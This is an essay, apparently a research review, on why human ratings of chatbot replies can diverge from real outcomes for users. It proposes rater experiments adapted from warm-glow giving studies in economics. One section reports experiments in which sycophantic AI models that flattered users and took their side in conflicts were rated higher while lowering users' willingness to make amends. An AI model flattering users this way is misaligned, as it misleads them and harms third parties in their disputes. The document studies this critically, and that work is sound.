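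A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed a larger gap between what people do and how they fare. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. The advice conversations had eight versions, which differed in how cautious and actionable the advice was and in whether the model had personal information about the user. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before and just after the conversation, and about 95 percent answered them again two to three weeks later.

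At the follow-up, 75.6 percent of the people who had asked for advice said they had acted on it, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who had also picked up suggestions. But the advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's just after the conversation, and by the follow-up the difference had gone. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better. An experimenter who had used advice-following as the outcome would have concluded that the personal advice worked.

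Participants had also rated the advice the day they received it. Their stated intention to follow it predicted whether they later reported following it, but their ratings of its value, safety and concreteness did not predict this in the same analysis. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. People who act on advice may be more motivated to begin with.

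Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both conversations helped people equally or neither helped. All its outcomes were self-reported, including whether people had followed the advice, and a general well-being score could miss a specific benefit such as an overdue visit to the doctor. The trial also didn't compare comforting advice with practical advice, so it measures the value of advice in general and provides little evidence about what raters reward.

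Ratings can change over time even when the model stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the model had information about them. An experimenter who compares first-day ratings of one model with fifth-day ratings of another may therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for a difference in quality.

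### Advice that takes the user's side

In the trials of warmth and personal advice, people liked something that made little lasting difference to them. Ratings and outcomes conflict more when people like advice that may do harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they have done.

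The three experiments included 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people had eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a real conflict from their past.

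| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43 to 62 percent higher with sycophancy | 25 percent higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21 to 28 percent lower | 10 percent lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

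One of the experiments with imagined disputes separated agreement from friendliness by giving each verdict in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on ratings of quality, on participants' belief that they were right or on their willingness to make amends. Raters responded to whether the reply took their side. A measure of feel based only on warm wording would not have captured this, so an experimenter who wants two replies to feel the same has to match how far they agree with the user as well as how warm they sound.

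People may have preferred the sycophantic replies because they enjoyed being told they were right or because they believed it. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who believes that a neutral adviser has found her in the right has a good reason to rate the advice highly and no reason to apologise. In the equation for ratings, that belief belongs in the outcome term. Telling raters how such conflicts turned out would help to separate the two explanations, and some experiments on consumer advice already do something similar by telling raters the results of a purchase.

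The outcome measure is also limited, because Cheng and colleagues mostly recorded what people intended to do, not whether they made up with the other person. In participants' letters to the other party, 75 percent of those who got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who got the sycophantic one. But some participants in the real conflicts may have been right, in which case being more willing to apologise would not be an improvement. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much flattery raised ratings and how much criticism lowered them.

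Any damage would fall partly on the other person in the quarrel, who never rates the conversation. An experimenter who measures only the user's welfare would miss that harm.

### Patients, doctors and hospital records

In health care, researchers can use records that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the chatbot. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, they were randomly assigned either to receive a link to a medical chatbot or not. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors.

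Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23 percent. Only 17.1 percent of the patients with access used it. If access affected only those patients, prescriptions among them fell by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.171). The changes matched the chatbot's advice, which usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time.

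Patients' opinions followed a different pattern. Among users who answered a survey, 84 percent called the chatbot very helpful. But about 83 percent of patients with access were very satisfied with the visit itself, compared with 86 percent of those without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Patients with access also found communication with the doctor less smooth. A developer who collected only ratings of the chatbot would have learned nothing about the prescriptions, the tests or the more awkward consultations.

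Patients' stated intentions also differed from their behaviour. Of the patients with access, 84.5 percent said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with 90 percent of the rest. But hospital records showed no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests the doctor ordered. The two results may not conflict, because the records covered everyone and only 13 percent of patients answered the survey. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only intentions.

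It isn't clear whether the hospital results were good or bad for patients. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may mean better care, but some patients may have gone without medicine they needed. Chen and colleagues do not try to settle whether patients were better off overall. An outcome measure can be accurate, independent of the ratings and based on thousands of visits without showing whether anyone benefited.

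*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google that compared experts' opinions with patients' own. Researchers randomly assigned US adults to an ordinary chatbot or to one that led them through a structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people. Three primary care doctors reviewed 272 of these without knowing the study's design, and patients returned 460 surveys.

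Both doctors and patients favoured the structured version. The doctors judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2 percent of its conversations, compared with 50.6 percent for the ordinary chatbot. Among patients, 73.8 percent felt prepared with the structured version and 57.0 percent with the ordinary chatbot. But the doctors' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. The researchers tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so a weaker one is possible.

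A developer choosing between the two chatbots would have reached the same decision by relying on either group. But the choice of group could matter a great deal for training a reward model, which learns from judgments of individual responses. The trial doesn't show which group judged better, because neither saw how the appointments went. The researchers surveyed patients again after 14 days but received answers for only 95 conversations.

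### Comfort as an outcome

Someone might object that this approach treats feeling better as a distraction from the real benefit, when comfort is sometimes the only help available. If a person's father has just died, a reply that makes the first night easier may do as much as any reply can. On this view, comfort is itself a result, and a rater who chooses the kind reply is responding to it.

Comfort is a benefit, as the objection says, but that doesn't make a high rating a good measure of it. Immediate comfort also can't be the only outcome measured. In the UK trial, people who chatted about hobbies felt slightly better straight afterwards than people who discussed their problems. A developer who optimized only for that feeling would train the chatbot to steer people away from discussing their problems.

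Experimenters can meet the objection by recording immediate comfort and later welfare as separate outcomes. Let C be the woman's relief that evening, in points on a ten-point distress scale, and keep Y for her chance of getting the benefit back. The gap between two replies' scores then has three parts:

r_A − r_B = c(C_A − C_B) + a(Y_A − Y_B) + b(F_A − F_B)

The new weight, c, is how strongly the rating responds to the applicant's relief. Among raters who knew that the benefit came back after either reply, 90 in 100 chose the comforting one. That is a lead of 2.20, and because the comforting reply was two points warmer, the feel weight, b, was 1.10. Now suppose that similar raters also learn that applicants were equally calm that evening after either reply, and that 69 in 100 still choose the comforting one. The lead falls to 0.80, so b is only 0.40. The other 1.40 of the original lead came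 from the relief the raters had expected. If they had expected the comforting reply to bring two more points of relief, c is 0.70.

Recording relief and outcomes separately also shows people the trade-off behind their disagreement about comfort, which a single helpfulness rating hides. Suppose the comforting reply gives the woman two more points of relief than the practical one, but the practical one makes her 30 percentage points more likely to get her benefit. The comforting reply is better for her only if each point of relief that evening is worth more than a 15-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting the benefit. People may reasonably disagree about whether it is, and the woman's own view should carry particular weight.

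The two outcomes are not fully independent, because relief can affect later welfare. A calmer person may find it easier to fill in a form, or may feel so reassured that she puts it off. If the experimenter assigns replies at random, the later measure includes both kinds of effect. Relief is still worth recording when it has no later effect. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants had up to 20 conversations each. Talking to a warmer model lifted their mood slightly, which was a real benefit even though it shrank over time and their health scores at the end of the month were no better.

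Comfort is still hard to measure without asking for the rating again, because "Did this reply comfort you?" is very close to "Was this reply good?" Kirk and colleagues instead asked people about their mood immediately before and after each conversation and looked at the change. The experimenter could ask the woman how distressed she is before she reads the reply and again later that evening, in a message that doesn't mention the chatbot.

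## Testing for warm glow when the outcome is fixed

An experimenter can arrange for a choice to have no effect on the outcome. Someone who still gives up money to make that choice must want something other than the result. Economists have used this idea to test donors for warm glow. It can be adapted to raters, with the important difference that a rating usually costs nothing.

### A gift that changes nothing

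Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* (2008), had 144 people at a Minnesota university divide money between themselves and a charity that would receive the same total whatever they gave. Each participant chose a charity from a list of ten, and the experimenters promised it $10. The participant then received $10 and decided how much to pass on. For every dollar the participant gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so a $2 gift reduced their contribution to $8. The instructions stated in capital letters that the charity would receive "neither more nor less than $10". In the last of the six sessions, both sums were $15.

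A pure altruist has no reason to give here, because the charity's total, G, stays at $10 whatever she does. An impure altruist still gains utility from her own gift, g. In the tax example, her utility function was 0.5 ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g, where x is the money she keeps. The G term is now constant, so she maximises 0.5 ln(10 − g) + 0.1 ln g. Her best gift is 10 × 0.1/0.6, or $1.67. The donor who feels only warm glow, with weights of 0.7 on the money she keeps and 0.3 on her gift, gives $3.

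Because of the logarithm, anyone in the model who feels any warm glow gives something. Real people may feel a little and still keep all their money, so the test can confirm that warm glow exists but can't rule it out in someone who gives nothing.

Participants recorded their decisions under code numbers, so nobody could admire or thank them for giving. One participant, drawn at random, went with an experimenter to post the cheques, so the others could trust that the money would arrive. Afterwards, 102 participants correctly answered a survey question about how much a charity would get in total if a participant passed on $5. About 57 percent of them had given something, and their average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was about 20 percent of the endowment. Including the other participants did not change the results significantly.

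In earlier experiments, where gifts did add to a charity's income, participants had given between 30 and 50 percent. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that warm glow accounts for between two-fifths and two-thirds of ordinary laboratory giving. But the experiments being compared used different participants and procedures, and some crowd-out experiments suggest that warm glow is weak.

Confusion is a particular danger in this design because it can only inflate the estimate of warm glow. An altruist who doesn't realise that her gift is pointless will give, and the experimenter will count her gift as warm glow. For the last four sessions, Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz just before the decision. Among people who understood the task, 77 percent gave without the quiz and 51 percent gave with it, though the average gift did not fall. The quiz may not explain the whole difference,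 since donors in the first two sessions could also choose to have their names listed for the charity.

People also give when they take this test online with much smaller sums. In *Measuring strength of altruistic motives*, Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2025) gave 357 people 100 points each, worth £1 in total, so giving cost them little. Participants first made the fixed-outcome decision. They then got an unexpected second chance to give, this time with gifts that added to the charity's total. About 36 percent gave only at the first stage, 48 percent gave at both, and 9 percent gave only at the second, as a pure altruist would.

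People who gave only at the first stage count as warm-glow givers in this scheme. But 83 of them, well over half, had given away all their points by then and had none left for the second stage. Some of them might have given again if they could.

### Kindness to the experimenter

Each dollar a participant gave in Minnesota saved the experimenters a dollar. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledged that some people may have given to spare them the expense, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. In *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving*, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2011) tried to measure how much kindness to the experimenter matters. At the University of Southampton, 238 people each made three decisions about how to divide £10, knowing that only one would count. In one, they could share it with the experimenters. In another, they could share it with a charity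 that would receive £10 in total regardless of their gift, as in Minnesota. In the third, they could share it with a charity that would gain the amount they gave. The order of the decisions was random, so the averages in each row below come from different people.

| Who could receive part of the £10 | Average gift when this decision came first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenters | £2.57 | £1.38 | £1.22 |
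| A charity whose total stayed at £10 | £2.80 | £1.62 | £1.14 |
| A charity that gained the gift | £4.79 | £4.17 | £3.80 |

People gave about as much to the experimenters as to the charity whose total was fixed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. One participant who gave £4 to the charity explained, "I wanted to help the uni save some money".

Giving to an experimenter may bring a warm glow too, so it would be a mistake to subtract those gifts and conclude that hardly any warm glow remains. Tonin and Vlassopoulos therefore worked out an upper and a lower bound. Of the 60 people who faced the fixed-total charity first, 27 gave it nothing. Another 12 gave it £4.04 on average but gave the experimenters nothing, so kindness to the experimenters can't explain their gifts. The remaining 21 gave the charity £5.70 on average and gave to the experimenters as well. The upper bound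 counts all the money given to the charity as warm glow, which averages £2.80 over the 60 people, or 28 percent of the endowment. For the lower bound, they assumed that the 21 felt at least as much warm glow as the 12, and counted £4.04 for each of the 33 givers. That averages £2.22 over the 60 people, or 22 percent.

The lower bound depends heavily on that assumption. If the 21 had given only out of kindness to the experimenters, only the gifts of the 12 would count, and the average would drop to 81 pence, or 8 percent. That is unlikely, since the people who gave to the experimenters were also more generous to a charity that gained from their gift. Still, the estimate is based on only 12 people, and its standard error is 64 pence.

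People gave 48 percent of the endowment when the charity gained the gift and this was the first decision they made. Subtracting the 22 to 28 percent attributed to warm glow leaves 20 to 26 percent for pure altruism, so the two motives appear about equally strong.

In a quiz before the fixed-total decision, 98 of the 238 people made at least one mistake. Of those 98, 68 knew how much the charity would get, and their mistakes were mostly about how much the experimenters would contribute. Tonin and Vlassopoulos kept the 196 people who understood the charity's total and had made no mistakes about the other two decisions. They found very similar results among the 133 who made no mistakes at all. The version published in 2014, *An experimental investigation of intrinsic motivations for giving*, attributes the errors to sloppiness or to a defensible reading of the question. It also concludes that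 the fixed-total decision is not a clean test of warm glow.

### Generosity that wears off

The table also provides a second test that doesn't depend on fixing the charity's total. Gifts get smaller from left to right in every row. Tonin and Vlassopoulos argue that warm glow would produce this pattern and pure altruism would not.

A pure altruist cares about a gift only if it takes effect. If she makes three decisions and one is drawn to take effect, the cost of each gift and its benefit both have a one-in-three chance of becoming real. Because the two are equally likely, she makes each decision as if it were the only one. Someone who gives to feel generous may get that feeling as soon as she writes down the amount, whether or not that decision is drawn. If she does, she wants the feeling less when she makes the next decision.

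The impure altruist with $10 shows both effects. If she has a one-in-three chance of paying, she maximises 0.1 ln g + (1/3) × 0.5 ln(10 − g) and gives $3.75, more than twice the $1.67 she gives when the decision is certain to count. Suppose she then faces the same decision again, and half of her earlier generosity still counts towards how generous she feels. The warm-glow term becomes 0.1 ln(g + 1.875), and she gives $2.58. This assumes she doesn't look ahead when making the first gift. So drawing one decision at random makes warm glow look stronger than it would in a single real decision. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest this as a reason their upper bound of 28 percent is higher than the 20 percent in Minnesota.

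The average gift to the fixed-total charity fell by £1.66, from £2.80 when it came first to £1.14 when it came third. They argue that warm glow accounts for at least that much of the first gift, or 59 percent. They also considered whether people had learned which recipients were more deserving. People who had already seen the charities might then give less to the experimenters. But gifts to charities should also have risen after people saw the experimenters as an alternative, and they fell.

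Other explanations are harder to exclude. By the third decision, some people may have better understood that a gift to the fixed-total charity was pointless, or felt that they had done enough. The second feeling may be much the same as warm glow wearing off. When the gift increased what the charity received, the decline was only 21 percent, and the drop between the first and second positions was statistically weak. The wish to return a favour to the experimenters might wear off in the same way.

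A follow-up supports the idea that the act of deciding satisfies people. In *Experimental evidence of self-image concerns as motivation for giving*, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2013) told participants which decision the draw had picked, then gave them an unannounced chance to keep the whole £10. About a third of those who had decided to give took their gift back. Someone moved only by concern for the recipient would have had no reason to. But giving was now certain to cost participants money, when before it only might have, and that makes it less attractive to anyone who gives for the feeling. In a small test that Chan and colleagues describe, 18 people made the fixed-outcome decision twice in a row, and none of them gave anything the second time.

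### The same payoffs, described differently

Participants may also respond to how an experimenter describes a payment. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) gave some participants $18 and their chosen charity $2, and gave others $15 and their charity $5. Everyone could then give more. The experimenters described these same amounts in two ways. Some participants were told only the amounts, while others were told that they had been allotted $20 and that a tax had moved $2 or $5 of it to the charity.

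Changing the allocation from $2 to $5 moves $3 from the participant to the charity, so a pure altruist should give $3 less under both descriptions. Crowd-out was close to zero with the neutral description and nearly 100 percent with the tax description.

Crumpler and Grossman explain the difference by warm glow. Participants who hear about the tax can feel that they have already given, so they reduce their gifts accordingly, while those who don't hear about it have no such feeling and give as usual. This goes beyond Andreoni's model, in which paying a tax brings no warm glow. Participants may also have resented the tax, or taken the $5 as a hint about how much was enough. On any of these accounts, complete crowd-out can occur among people who are not pure altruists, so an experimenter who had used only the tax description would probably have mistaken them for pure altruists.

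### A protocol for raters

In the rater version, a person whose housing benefit has stopped takes the place of the charity. She gets the same verified solution whichever response the rater rewards.

1. The experimenter recruits applicants who have lost their benefit and who agree to let raters read their messages with the names removed.
2. A welfare adviser prepares a solution for each applicant, consisting of the right form, the deadline and a draft letter. A second adviser checks it.
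3. The experimenter writes two responses that both contain this solution word for word. The warm one adds sympathy and reassurance, and the plain one adds neutral sentences of about the same length.
4. Each rater reads an applicant's message and both responses. The instructions explain that the applicant will get the advisers' solution on a stated day whatever the rater chooses, that she will see neither response, and that nobody will use the choice to train a model.
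5. The rater answers a question about what the applicant will receive after each choice.
6. The rater gives a thumbs-up to one of the two responses, which appear on the screen in random order.
7. The experimenter sends the solution, and one of the raters, drawn at random, confirms that it went out.

The applicant must not see the response because a warm one might comfort her, and her comfort is an outcome. The choice also must not be used to train a model, because a rater might then reward warmth for the sake of future users. These restrictions ensure that the choice can't help anyone, but they make the task less like ordinary rating work, where choices do feed into training.

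The two responses have to differ in warmth and as little else as possible. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence over three levels each, from minimal to maximal, and asked participants after every two exchanges how they perceived it. Asking similar questions of people outside the main test would show whether the warm response also seems more competent than the plain one. Both responses should also agree with the applicant to the same extent, because agreement raised ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

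Crumpler and Grossman let participants pick their own charity. Letting raters pick an applicant, or the kind of assistant they evaluate, could by itself affect their ratings, even if it also made them care more about the task. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chose between a human and an AI as a partner for a supportive chat, and some didn't get the one they chose. Their ratings of the AI's empathy depended on whether they had got their choice, mainly because people who chose the AI and got it rated it highly. Yet when a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Assigning applicants and responses at random avoids this problem.

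The wording in step 4 also needs a separate test, since one mention of a tax made such a difference. Half the raters could read that advisers have already taken care of the applicant, and the other half only what she will receive and when. If the first group rewards the warm response much less often, the experimenter has measured a reaction to the wording along with the feel weight.

### When feel only breaks a tie

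The main weakness of this protocol is that raters lose nothing by giving a thumbs-up. A donor in Minnesota who cared only about the charity had a good reason to give nothing, because she could keep the money, but a rater who cares only about the applicant has no reason to choose either response. She may pick whichever is on the left, or the warm one because it is nicer to read. If she picks the warm one for that reason, she would still switch to the plain one if it were slightly better for the applicant.

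Danan (2006) points out in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* that someone who likes two options equally can settle on either one. A hundred indifferent raters could therefore all choose the warm response, although the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will split about 50–50. An experimenter using the formula would then estimate an enormous feel weight for people who care only about outcomes.

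This problem also affects the earlier estimate that one point of warmth counted as much as 24 percentage points of the applicant's chance of getting her money. That estimate relied on 90 of 100 raters choosing the comforting reply when the outcomes were equal. If most of the 90 were only breaking a tie, a one-point difference in the applicant's chances might have changed their choice, and the estimate is far too high. The equation assumes that raters trade warmth against outcomes at a steady rate, which is hardest to check when the outcomes are equal.

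A developer may not mind raters who use warmth only to break ties, because the recipient loses nothing when a rater picks the warmer of two equally useful responses. Raters who would accept a worse result in exchange for warmth are a greater concern. Both groups would pick the warmer of two responses with the same result, so that choice doesn't show which group a rater belongs to.

### Two repairs

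The simpler repair is to add a third button, "no difference". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties in preference data reflect real indifference and that researchers should not discard them as noise. A forced choice can make raters who all agree there is no difference look identical to raters who are evenly split over which response is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines ties in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from AI models. Ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median of 21.1 percent of votes for the closest pairs. Leaving out ties exaggerated the stronger model's lead.

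But a rater also gives up nothing by pressing "no difference", so an indifferent rater has no more reason to press it than to press "warm". She may avoid it because she feels a paid rater should have an opinion. A tired rater who does have an opinion may press it to save effort.

The other repair is to make people give up money to express a preference. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested adding a tiny sum to the option that a person had turned down. Any sum should make her switch if she was indifferent, but a small enough sum should not if she truly preferred her first choice. Danan turned the suggestion into a formal theory.

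Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, developed a version that needs only one question. People may name every option they would be happy with, they earn a small bonus for each one, and a computer then picks one of them at random. If this method is adapted to two responses, the rater earns 10 cents if she lets the computer decide which gets the thumbs-up, and nothing extra if she decides herself. A rater who cares only about the applicant has a reason to take the money, much as the pure altruist in Minnesota had a reason to keep hers.

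The bonus hides weak preferences. A rater who values rewarding the warm response at 4 cents will take the 10 cents and look indifferent. Bouacida shows that people may leave out options they like just as much as the one they name when there is no bonus, and may include options they like slightly less when there is one. As long as people choose consistently, their true preferences lie between the two answers.

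He tried this in a Paris laboratory, where 214 people chose among four paid tasks such as adding numbers and correcting spelling. Some had to pick a single task each time, but most could name several. Even without a bonus, only 15 percent always named a single task, so many people do express indifference when given the option. With a bonus of at most one cent, 18 percent gave exactly the same answers as without it, which identified their preferences fully. For another 40 percent, the two sets of answers gave consistent bounds on their preferences. The rest contradicted themselves at least once, though usually in only one or two of the eleven menus.

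### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an experimenter runs three versions of the protocol, with 100 raters in each and the same mix of people in every group. In each group, 20 raters would give up more than 10 cents to reward the warm response, and 25 like rewarding it but would give up less than that. Another 45 care only about the applicant and are indifferent between the two responses. The last 10 prefer the plain response, but by less than 10 cents.

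| Version | Warm | No difference, or let the computer choose | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 81 | – | 19 |
| Free "no difference" button | 60 | 27 | 13 |
| 10 cents for letting the computer choose | 20 | 80 | 0 |

In the forced choice, 36 of the 45 indifferent raters pick the warm response because it is pleasant to read. Together with the 45 who really prefer it, that makes 81. With a "no difference" button, 27 of the indifferent raters press it, but 15 still pick the warm response and 3 the plain one. When the computer option pays 10 cents, every rater who is indifferent or has a weak preference takes the money.

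The true share of raters who prefer the warm response is 45 percent. The experimenter doesn't know this, but can conclude from the last two versions that it lies between 20 and 60 percent. With the forced choice alone, the experimenter would have estimated 81 percent.

These results give very different feel weights depending on the options raters have and how ties are counted. If the warm response is two points warmer, the forced choice implies a lead of ln(81/19), or 1.45, and a feel weight of about 0.73. Adding the free button but discarding the ties gives an even higher lead of ln(60/13), or 1.53. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 73.5 against 26.5, a lead of 1.02 and a feel weight of 0.51. In the version with the bonus, the same method gives 60 against 40 and a feel weight of 0.20. These figures are rough because the formula isn't designed to handle ties, but the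 forced choice makes warmth look more than three times as important as it does when raters have to pay.

A "no difference" option is easy to add, so an experimenter could use it in a large study to find out how often raters see a tie. The bonus gives stronger evidence that feel matters to some raters, because those raters turned down money. It would be best to run both, on separate groups, and to vary the size of the bonus. At one cent, most of the 25 raters with weak preferences would probably reveal them, although some people may not bother to think about one cent.

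The bonus also means that raters may again be acting out of kindness to the experimenter, who saves 10 cents whenever one of them turns it down. Another group could choose between two equally plain responses on the same terms. If 6 in 100 still give up the bonus, warmth can't be their reason, so up to 6 of the 20 who gave it up for the warm response may have had other reasons too. Subtracting those 6 is easier to defend here than the subtraction in Southampton, because the two groups differ only in whether one of the responses is warm, but it still assumes that raters' other reasons are equally common in both.

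Some raters may turn down the money out of honesty. A rater who believes the warm response is better written may not want to report "no difference" for 10 cents. Offering to let the computer choose avoids asking her to say something she thinks is false, but she may still feel that the better response deserves a thumbs-up. So even when she gives up money, we can't tell whether she is acting on that judgment or on the pleasure of rewarding kindness.

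The experimenter also has to pay the bonus every time a rater earns it. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the experimenter pays for only one, chosen at random, then rewarding each warm response costs the rater a fifth of a cent on average, while the rater can enjoy doing it 50 times. This would make warm glow look stronger than it is, as with the three decisions in Southampton.

If each rater judged several pairs, with the bonus paid for each, the experimenter could also look for the decline that Tonin and Vlassopoulos found. Raters who pay to reward warmth less often over time may be losing their warm glow, or they may be tired and happier to let the computer choose. Including some pairs of equally plain responses would help tell these explanations apart, because tiredness should reduce paid choices on those pairs too.

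## Measuring crowd-out at two levels of outside help

A fixed-outcome test can detect warm glow, but it can't measure how much the same person cares about the result, because she can't change it. In a crowd-out test, every dollar she gives reaches the recipient, so both motives can affect how much she cuts her giving to offset a tax.

### A single measurement

In his 1993 experiment, Andreoni put 108 economics students into groups of three. Each player had seven tokens and decided how many to put into a group fund, using a table that showed the earnings from every combination. Players who cared only about their own earnings would each put in three. Some groups faced a tax that automatically put two of each player's tokens into the fund, so players who cared only about their own earnings would add just one more.

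Players contributed an average of 2.78 tokens without the tax and 3.35 with it, including the two tokens the tax required. Their voluntary contributions were therefore 1.43 tokens lower with the tax, a crowd-out of about 72 percent. Players stayed in the same group for four rounds, and crowd-out rose to 84 percent in the last round.

Some of the shortfall may come from the rules, since a taxed player who wanted to contribute nothing still contributed two tokens. But taxed players also contributed four or more tokens in 39 percent of rounds, compared with 26 percent for untaxed players, which the rules can't explain. Andreoni considered the results consistent with warm glow but not direct evidence of it. The tax also guaranteed that the other players would contribute something, which may have made people less afraid of being exploited.

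Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, also point out that players had to guess what the others would do, and that an extra token sometimes raised a player's own earnings as well as everyone else's. Pure altruists of one plausible kind could settle on three, four or five tokens each, with or without the tax, so a wide range of results would be consistent with pure altruism.

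Bolton and Katok therefore used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to pass to another. Some students at Penn State started with $18 and their partners with $2, while others started with $15 and their partners with $5. A donor who wanted both people to finish with $10 would pass on $8 in the first case and $5 in the second, so the partner's extra $3 would reduce the gift by $3, which is complete crowd-out. Equal splits were common, but crowd-out averaged only about 74 percent. The difference from complete crowd-out was statistically significant (p = 0.045) only after they pooled two versions of the $15 condition.

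The two experiments seem to agree, but Bolton and Katok warn that this may be a coincidence, because Andreoni calculated crowd-out differently. Later experiments produced different results. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowd-out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* could not reject complete crowd-out in two of three comparisons, but did reject it in the one closest to Andreoni's design.

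### Same crowd-out, different motives

Even an exact measurement of 72 or 74 percent would not show how strong a donor's warm glow is. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues explain why with the utility function used for the impure altruist in the tax example, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here α is the weight on the recipient's total help, G, and β is the weight on the donor's own gift, g. The remaining weight goes to x, the money she keeps. These weights describe how someone gives money, and they are separate from a and b, the outcome weight and feel weight in a rating. If the donor has w dollars and others have already given H, her best gift is

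g = ½ [k + √(k² + 4βHw)], where k = (α + β)w − (1 − α)H

A donor with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10 who has $46 gives $21.46 when others have given $4 (k = 20.6). If the experimenter moves $6 from her to the recipient, she has $40, outside help rises to $10, and she gives $16.43. She has cut her gift by $5.02, or 84 percent of the $6. If others have given $28 instead, she gives $14.86 before the same transfer and $11.46 after it, a cut of $3.40, or 57 percent of the $6.

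Her preferences are the same throughout. Crowd-out falls because an extra dollar matters less to her as the recipient's total grows, while the pleasure of giving a dollar herself doesn't depend on what others have given. In the model, the last dollar of her gift is worth α/G to her for the recipient's sake and β/g for the pleasure of giving. Concern for the recipient makes up 77 percent of her reason to give that dollar when outside help is $4, and half when it is $34.

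A researcher who measures crowd-out only once can't tell this donor from some very different people. The donors in the table all have $40 when others have given $10, and all would take back about 80 cents of each dollar of a small tax. The first three pairs of weights come from a graph in Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' paper, and the last pair comes from its text.

| Altruism weight (α) | Warm-glow weight (β) | Gift | Crowd-out as outside help rises from $4 to $10 | Crowd-out as it rises from $28 to $34 |
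|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | $4.74 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | $16.43 | 84% | 57% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $26.74 | 82% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.80 | $32.00 | 80% | 80% |

At the low level of help, crowd-out differs by no more than ten percentage points among the four donors. At the high level it differs widely, and the donor with the least warm glow has the lowest crowd-out because she has almost stopped giving by then and has little left to cut. Low crowd-out at one level of help is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a donor's warm glow.

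The sizes of the gifts also differ, and a researcher who fully trusted the formula could use them to identify the weights. Measuring crowd-out at a second level of outside help would test the formula as well. Impure altruism predicts that crowd-out will fall as outside help rises, so if it stayed the same or increased, that would be evidence against the model.

### Books for a child after a fire

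Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this prediction with 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had extensive fire damage. A research foundation had promised a fixed sum for books for the child, and the student could add to it. The American Red Cross would give the child the books just after the fire. The instructions said that nobody else was providing books, so each student knew exactly how much help the child would get.

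Each student made six decisions in random order, knowing that one would be drawn and carried out. In four of them she had $40 and the foundation gave $4, $10, $28 or $34. In the other two she had $46 and the foundation gave $4 or $28. Comparing the decision at $46 and $4 with the one at $40 and $10 measures crowd-out at a low level of outside help, and comparing the decision at $46 and $28 with the one at $40 and $34 measures it at a high level. Decisions were anonymous, and one participant watched the procedures and posted the cheques.

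The students gave $20.82 on average. In 12.5 percent of decisions they gave everything or nothing, which distorts a simple calculation of crowd-out. For example, a pure altruist with α = 0.40 who has $46 gives $1.60 when the foundation gives $28. After the $6 transfer she would like to reduce her gift by $6, but she can only reduce it to zero. Her crowd-out therefore appears to be 27 percent, even though she feels no warm glow.

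Before correction for these corner choices, crowd-out was 94 percent at the low level of help and 77 percent at the high level. After correction, it was 97 percent and 82 percent. Crowd-out at the low level is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowd-out, while at the high level it is significantly below complete (p = 0.034). Researchers who had tested only the low level would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

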